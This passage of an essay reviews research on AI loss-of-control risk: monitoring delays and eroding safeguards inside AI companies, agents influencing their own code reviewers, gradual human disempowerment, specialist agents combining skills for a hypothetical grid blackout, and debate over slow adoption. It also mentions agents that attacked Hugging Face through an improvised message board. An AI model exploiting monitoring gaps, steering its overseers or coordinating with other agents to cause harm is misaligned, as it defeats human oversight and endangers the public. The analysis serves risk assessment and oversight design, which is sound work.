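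*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar delay inside an AI company. The paper uses public documents to model a typical developer whose coding agent can change the company's own software. Those documents describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. If the agent acted every ten seconds, a modest speed assumed for illustration, it would take 180 more actions in that time. Anthropic checks each action before it takes effect, which closes part of this gap, but people still see the most serious records only afterwards.

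Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods, one of which examines how safeguards wear down through ordinary use. For example, staff remove an alarm that has never caught anything, grant a few exceptions to get urgent work done, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision may be sensible, but the same pressure leads to all of them, so the safeguards weaken together. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. That rises to about 27 in 1,000 if each safeguard comes to miss 30%.

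Several of their other findings concern an agent whose work influences the people and tools that check it. The agent sends reviewers an explanation along with its code, and they may check that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Over months, the agent also writes more of the code and tests that reviewers treat as normal, so a mistake it makes consistently can become part of the standard. Both can happen without the agent deceiving anyone, so a deception score would not reveal them.

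Carlucci and colleagues haven't shown that any of this happens at a real company, because that would take internal data they didn't have. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw the diagram differently and find other dangers, and they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Their results are therefore best treated as a list of things to check. Some checks are simple. For example, the published safety frameworks they studied give someone the authority to extend a model's use before an audit is complete, but don't specify who can restrict it again. A company that has given someone that power could say so in a sentence.

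### Losing influence without a takeover

In these cases, a company at least has someone whose job is to stop the AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) considers losses of control that don't depend on a particular system escaping. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a town that depends on AI to organise its food deliveries has lost control of its food supply if the software fails and nobody remembers how to do the work.

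Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that something like this could happen to humanity as a whole. In their view, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, but at least as much because they depend on human work. A company needs people to do its work and buy its products, and a state needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices. Even a government that cares little about its citizens therefore has some reason to keep them healthy and cooperative.

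Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the US economy, and workers' pay accounts for about 60%. If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to make what those people need. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues identify several pressures that could cause this without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a competitor whose AI decides faster. Copying an AI system is far quicker than training another employee. Employers must follow wage and safety rules when they hire people but have few comparable duties when they use AI. And if young people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, giving employers even more reason to automate.

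People might stay rich through all this while losing their say in what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot meet their basic needs. Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farmland, described earlier, ends similarly.

This scenario could happen even if no AI system had a dangerous capability profile and every system did exactly what its owner asked. The abilities that matter are those of a good accountant, manager, programmer or companion, which would not alarm a tester. The danger comes from how many jobs AI can do and how many organisations use it, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after release, in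 how society adopts AI and how people without work meet their needs.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), she contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an accumulation of smaller harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. These harms weaken society and reinforce one another until they set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse.

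In the blackout scenario, false messages might have taught people to ignore official warnings, and the grid company might have replaced most of its experienced repair staff. An attack that would have cut the power for an afternoon before these changes could then cut it for weeks. Because society had become easier to harm, the attacking system would need much less ability to do the same damage. A capability threshold based on last year's defences would be too high, even if testers measured the system's hacking skill perfectly.

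### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that people would notice and resist. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe almost only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

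Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the basic objection and reply that each institution people would use to resist is under pressure too. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares the usual responses to a shell game, because each one moves the hard part of the problem to an institution that nobody is examining at that moment. Someone who hears that workers will lose economic power answers that the state will redistribute the money, and someone who hears that the state may stop responding to citizens answers that democratic culture will prevent it.

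This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that another institution will deal with the problem, but it doesn't prove that every institution will fail, since pressure on a legislature is not control of it. Wiblin, interviewing David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", asks why people wouldn't simply grow richer if they own all the AI systems and receive the profits. Duvenaud agrees that such protections are worth trying to set up. But ownership helps only if most people have a share, and only as long as courts and governments enforce it. It also leaves open the relative version of disempowerment, in which the owners are wealthy but AI systems make nearly all the decisions.

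When people object matters more than whether they do. The general strike against the Kapp Putsch worked because the new regime needed the strikers. Suppose, as a simplified example, that pay for human work starts at 60% of the economy and that this share shrinks by a tenth each year. It would be about 35% after five years and 21% after ten. Voters would have two or three national elections in that decade, far more warning than in a sudden takeover, but a strike in the tenth year would hurt the economy much less than one in the first. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is least visible.

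Jedlička is right that a smooth decline without conflict is unlikely, but he doesn't conclude that people would be safe. He expects AI's future to branch, reverse or change suddenly, and thinks the biggest disruption could come before very powerful AI exists, from how people react to the expectation of it. Resistance might stop disempowerment, or it might cause unrest that makes societies more fragile. History supports his view that people react to technology, but he uses it only as a guide and doesn't estimate how often such reactions succeed.

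Kulveit's group has not tested its argument either, and one of its own figures counts against it. Workers' share of the American economy has stayed close to 60% for over a century, through several waves of automation. The group answers that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and left people other work, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. If the group is right, workers' share should eventually fall and stay low. Anyone could check for this warning sign, but it might appear only after people had lost some of their ability to respond.

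### Agents whose skills add up

The many AI systems in these slow scenarios don't have to cooperate or even know about one another. A few agents that do cooperate could cause harm much faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with compatible goals fail to coordinate, agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents cooperate in ways that people don't want. It also warns that a group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has alone.

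Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop that last idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They point out that most safety work assumes general intelligence will arrive in a single system. They suggest that it might first appear as a patchwork of specialised agents that pass tasks to one another, much as a company can build an aircraft that none of its employees could build alone.

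Three specialists could cause the blackout in the same way. Each specializes in a different step (breaking in, persuading or planning), succeeding at it 55% of the time and at each of the other two steps only 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, each specialist working alone would cause the blackout about once in 730 attempts. If each does the step it is best at and the handovers between them are perfect, the group succeeds about 17% of the time. Even if each of the two handovers fails one time in five, the group succeeds about 11% of the time.

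The regulator who restricts only models with a score above 60% would restrict none of the three. Testing each model on the whole chain wouldn't help much either. That test would catch the single model that scored 55% at all three steps, but each of these three would nearly always fail it, because they have the dangerous combination of abilities only when someone connects them.

Testing every possible group of models is impractical. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting different numbers of copies or different tools. Testers would have to use a threat model to choose a few plausible groups. STPA hasn't yet solved this problem, since Barrett and colleagues explicitly leave interactions between several AI agents out of their analysis.

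But cooperation has drawbacks. The agents have to find suitable partners, understand one another's work and trust the results. A mistake by the first can mislead the other two. Their communication also gives people something to observe that would be absent if one model had all three skills. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another in controlled markets with identities, records and limits on what can pass to the outside world. This would work only for agents that stay in the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face made their own message board out of a service meant for something else.

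Joint profiles matter most while abilities are uneven. If one model becomes excellent at everything, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, specialist models would add little to it, and the danger would again lie in a single system that testers can examine. But many agents together can also do harm even if none of them has a rare skill. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another's sales. Any one of those programs might have seemed safe if tested alone in a calm market.

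### Capability and power

A model's surroundings can add danger, but they can also protect people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base much of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this point. They argue that catastrophic risk depends on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that a capable system doesn't automatically have any. For example, even a brilliant adviser can't affect how a power station runs until someone follows the advice or hands over the controls.

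Narayanan and Kapoor give two main reasons to expect a gap between an AI model's capabilities and its effects in the world. First, defences exist outside the model. A fraudster's request for a friendly email is hard for a model to distinguish from an honest one, but email filters, browsers and banks can still stop the fraud. Second, organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays for AI, which would give people time to find faults and write rules before AI systems control anything important.

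If they are right, many takeover stories skip the hardest step. An author who lists hacking, persuasion and planning still has to explain how the system uses those skills to gain lasting control of a grid that people are trying to take back. Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom on similar grounds, and RAND's requirement that an AI control physical systems depends on the same distinction between having skills and keeping control.

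The argument is weaker for abilities that are themselves ways of gaining power. A system that can break into networks may not have to wait for a company to adopt it. Persuasion can also sway the people who decide what to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the later experiment, an AI raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did. This result counts somewhat against the prediction, but the sums were pence, and donors may not regard a gift as against their interests.

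Adoption may also be faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied in July 2025 that doctors, lawyers and officials were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions to approve them. AI companies face even fewer obstacles. Claude took the lead on a growing share of Anthropic's research within six months, and the company didn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to change. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore offers little protection against a threat that begins inside an AI company.

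Kulveit's group would accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor write about power. In the group's scenario, AI systems have power only because people give it to them, one useful task after another. Slow adoption by itself only delays this transfer of power, though the extra time is valuable if people use it to protect their influence.

The disagreement had narrowed by November 2025, when Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint essay with several *AI 2027* authors. Both sides agreed that AI systems should not yet control critical infrastructure. They also agreed that AI would remain a normal technology for some time, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They still disagreed, mostly about how soon such AI would arrive and how quickly it would spread.

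### Why developers still test abilities

These omissions don't make capability lists a mistake. Shevlane and colleagues deliberately set social risks of this kind aside, so it would be unfair to fault their list for missing gradual disempowerment. The criticism is fairer when a company or regulator treats a good result on the list as proof that a model is safe in general.

A capability test also has a practical advantage over the broader accounts, because a developer can run it before release, when withholding the model is still easy. By the time anyone can measure how a model has changed the labour market or which other agents it works with, millions of people may depend on it. Another laboratory can also repeat a hacking test within weeks and may show that the first result was wrong, but nobody can check in this way whether a society would have resisted.

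The broader accounts are often vague as well. Stix and colleagues assessed 40 loss-of-control scenarios from the literature and found only 12 concrete enough to place on a graph of severity and persistence. Many small harms probably could interact in a complex society, but that claim fits almost any future. It becomes useful when an author specifies which harms would worsen which others and what people would see if that were happening.

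Some system-level claims can already meet this standard. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report what share of agents' work they monitor, how long they take to act on an alert, how much AI-written code each reviewer handles, and how many old exceptions to the rules are still in force. An outside auditor would see the full figures, and the public would get a summary that doesn't help attackers. If the time from alert to action rose from ten minutes to an hour, the auditor could show, without predicting a catastrophe, that control had weakened.

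These figures are most informative alongside capability tests. Carlucci and colleagues warn that replacing a model can suddenly make a company's safeguards unsuitable, because the company designed its monitoring around the old model's behavior. A ten-minute response may be quick enough for an agent that needs a day to break into a server, but too slow for one that needs five minutes. The company can find out which kind it has only by testing the new model.
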